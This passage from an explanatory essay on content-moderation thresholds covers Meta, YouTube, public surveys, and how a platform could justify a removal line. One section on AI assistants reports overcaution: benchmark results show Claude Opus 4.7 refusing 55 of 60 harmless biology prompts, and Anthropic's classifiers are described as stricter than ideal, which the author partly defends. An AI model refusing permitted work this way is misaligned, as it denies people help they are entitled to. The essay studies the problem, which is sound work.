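| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

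The share roughly tripled in 18 months. Meta's explanation for the second quarter of 2025 is the best evidence that avoiding wrongful removals left more harmful content up. Meta said it had since taken steps to limit the increase.

However, the table doesn't show how much of the tripling came from the new policy. Meta estimates prevalence by having people label a sample of content, and those people have thresholds too. If new training makes them stricter, measured prevalence rises even when users see the same posts. Better training had already raised the figure for violent content this way before the policy changed, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024). In March 2026, Meta also said that its next reports would reflect the use of AI tools to measure prevalence, so the latest figure may partly depend on how strict those tools are.

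Prevalence stayed about the same for most other kinds of content, which Meta presents as a sign that the new approach did little harm. SMEX, a digital rights organization, objects that the new policies also changed how Meta assesses violations such as hate speech. If a platform raises its line from 5 to 6, leaving up a post at 5.5 no longer counts as missed harm, and removing it now counts as a mistake. Measured prevalence can therefore fall while users see more of what they used to report.

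Meta changed several things at once, so the effect of any one change is hard to isolate. It ended its US fact-checking program and began testing notes written by users, while continuing to hide bullying from teenagers automatically. Its reports compare one quarter with the next rather than similar users under the old and new rules.

### YouTube's limit on how much of a video may break the rules

Since December 18, 2024, YouTube has let a video in the public interest stay up even if half of it breaks the rules. The limit had been a quarter, according to The Star's *YouTube loosens rules guiding the moderation of videos* (2025), a republished *New York Times* article based on YouTube's training material. Public interest covers debate about elections, race, gender, abortion, immigration and other topics. YouTube also told moderators to take doubtful cases to their superiors instead of removing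 the video.

A limit on the quantity of rule-breaking content does not account for its severity. One sentence inciting murder is a tiny part of a three-hour video, while a two-minute clip of mild insults may break the rules from start to finish. The American obscenity test based on a work's dominant theme has the same weakness.

YouTube's examples suggest that its judgments about severity mattered more than the new limit. One was a 43-minute video with a slur about a transgender person. Another was a Korean video more than three hours long, in which a commentator imagined the country's former president in a guillotine. A single slur or remark takes up far less than a quarter of a video, so both would have passed the old limit too. YouTube left them up because it judged the violation minor or the risk low. It reasoned that an execution by guillotine was "not feasible". Two moderators could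 easily disagree about a judgment like this.

YouTube removed 192,586 videos for hate and abuse in the first three months of 2025, 22% more than a year earlier. The number of removals also depends on how many hateful videos people upload and how many YouTube finds, so the looser policy may have had an effect despite the increase. It would be more useful to know how many videos stayed up only because of the new limit, and what viewers thought of them.

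### Where the public draws the line

Surveys avoid one problem with company figures, because researchers can show everyone the same posts and ask what should happen to them.

Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, asked 1,696 Facebook users in eight countries to judge 66 kinds of harmful content. Participants said how much they would fine the person who posted the content and how much Facebook should spend to remove it immediately. By this measure, Americans rated child exploitation imagery almost 15 times as severe as clickbait. On a five-point scale of how upsetting the content was, its score was only 1.9 times that of clickbait. A platform that averages five-point scores may therefore treat the worst content as much closer to clickbait than its users do.

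The countries agreed about the most and least severe harms but often disagreed about those in between. For depictions of self-injury, the highest and lowest national rankings were 45 places apart. Only about 100 people per country rated each kind of content, so some of these gaps are probably due to chance. But where countries really rank harms differently, moving a single worldwide line up or down won't resolve the disagreement.

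Republicans and Democrats in the US come closer to disagreeing only about the threshold. Solomon, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *Illusory interparty disagreement*, asked 3,357 Americans what they would do with hateful posts if they ran a social media platform. The posts varied in whom they attacked, who wrote them, and whether they contained criticism, incivility, dehumanizing language or incitement. Both parties gave higher priority to removing attacks on Black people and Jews than attacks on white people, and both removed more posts as the language got worse. But in most comparisons Democrats were 10 to 20 percentage points more likely to remove posts, and for dehumanizing language the gap was 24.9 points.

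The match isn't perfect, since Democrats removed attacks on Palestinians more readily than attacks on white people and Republicans did not. Each participant also judged only four examples, so individuals could rank posts differently even if the party averages are similar.

Participants often mistook this for a disagreement about categories. Democrats overestimated how often Republicans would remove attacks on white people and underestimated how often they would remove attacks on Black people. A platform that relied on its users' impressions of one another would therefore misjudge the kind of disagreement its users have.

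Even very severe posts can divide people almost equally. In 2019, Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues showed invented posts to 2,622 Americans and Germans (*Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation*, 2025). People were 55 percentage points more likely to want the platform to act on extremely violent posts than on moderately discriminatory ones, and 34 points more likely for extreme insults. Yet at most 52% wanted to delete "Women should be punched in the face", one of the six most hateful statements. Majority rule would keep or remove it by a narrow margin, while a rule that removes a post when 25% of raters want it deleted would easily remove it.

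About 60% of people rated that statement very or extremely hateful, so some who considered it severe would still have left it up. Participants who judged eight posts in a row also rated the later ones less hateful than the first but became more willing to delete them. A platform that infers removal decisions from harm scores could therefore put the line in the wrong place.

People in different countries also disagree about what to do with the same post. *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences* (Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 13,475 people in ten countries about a post that called for punishing "filthy animals". The share who wanted the platform to delete the post or suspend its author ranged from 56% in the United States to 82% in France. If a platform removed posts only when four out of five people in a country agreed, it would remove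 this one in France but not in the United States.

One post can't show whether the countries rank posts differently, but the survey does suggest that values matter. Before seeing the post, people placed themselves on a scale from protecting free speech to preventing harm. Those near the harm-prevention end were more likely than those near the free-speech end to want removal or suspension, by 11 percentage points in Slovakia and 30 in Sweden and the United States. More training for moderators wouldn't remove that kind of difference.

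### Harmless requests that AI assistants refuse

An AI assistant that refuses a harmless request makes a mistake much like a wrongful removal. Such refusals have become rare on everyday subjects. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on 7,664 prompts from ten public collections. The older collections designed to catch needless refusals were close to saturated, so they no longer reveal much about the downsides of strictness.

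Biology is different. *RefusalBench* (2026) sorts biological research prompts into three levels of risk. Its results for two of Anthropic's models, which the company has since followed with newer ones, imply these counts:

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Riskier prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55 of 60 | 120 of 120 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 60 | 120 of 120 |

Sonnet already refused all the riskier prompts, so on this test Opus's extra strictness only added 30 refusals of harmless ones. The 60 attempts came from just 12 prompts, each tried five times, so the exact rates are uncertain. Some scientists would also have good reasons to ask the riskier questions, and refusing them would be a mistake too.

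A model's line can also depend on how the request is framed. Amazon Nova Pro refused 0.6% of the prompts in the standard version and 86.7% in another, so a single refusal rate describes its behaviour poorly.

Anthropic has openly accepted some false alarms. When it released its Claude Fable 5 model, it added classifiers, separate programs that check for dangerous uses in fields such as cybersecurity and biology. It described these safeguards as "stricter than would be ideal" and warned that harmless requests would sometimes trigger them. On its ordinary usage policies, by contrast, Anthropic found that the model very rarely refused harmless prompts. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic again chose a wider safety margin in cybersecurity, though with fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch.

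Some extra caution makes sense here, because a blocked programmer loses some time, while a successful cyberattack can hurt thousands of people, and the user's own filter wouldn't protect them. But to judge whether the margin is the right size, we would need to know how many harmless requests the classifiers block for each dangerous one they stop.

### The data that would justify a particular quantile

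When a platform chooses between two lines, only the posts between them matter, and overall averages can hide mistakes on those posts. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts with 91% precision. If it then lowers its line and removes another 1,000, half of them by mistake, overall precision falls only to 87%.

A moderator who wants to defend requiring two flags out of five instead of three should study posts that get exactly two. A large panel drawn from the platform's users could say whether each one should come down. The sample should include posts that nobody reported and no filter caught, or it will leave out the harm the platform misses. The moderator should also count both kinds of mistake in the same unit. Meta's precision counts removed posts, while its prevalence counts views, so a moderator can't tell from the two figures whether missed harm or wrongful removal affects more people.

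The platform also has to measure how much harm each kind of mistake does. For mild posts near the line, it could leave up a random half and remove the rest. It could then check whether people targeted by the remaining posts start posting less or leave the site, and whether people whose posts were removed do the same. For severe harms, it would have to rely on past cases and on interviews with the people affected.

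Finally, the platform should have its reviewers label the same set of old posts every quarter, so that it doesn't mistake a change in its reviewers for a change in what its users see.

These data allow a short argument for a quantile. If 40% of users find a typical two-flag post harmful, the platform should remove it after two flags as long as leaving it up is more than 1.5 times as bad for each of those users as removing it is for each of the others. Otherwise, the platform should wait for a third flag.
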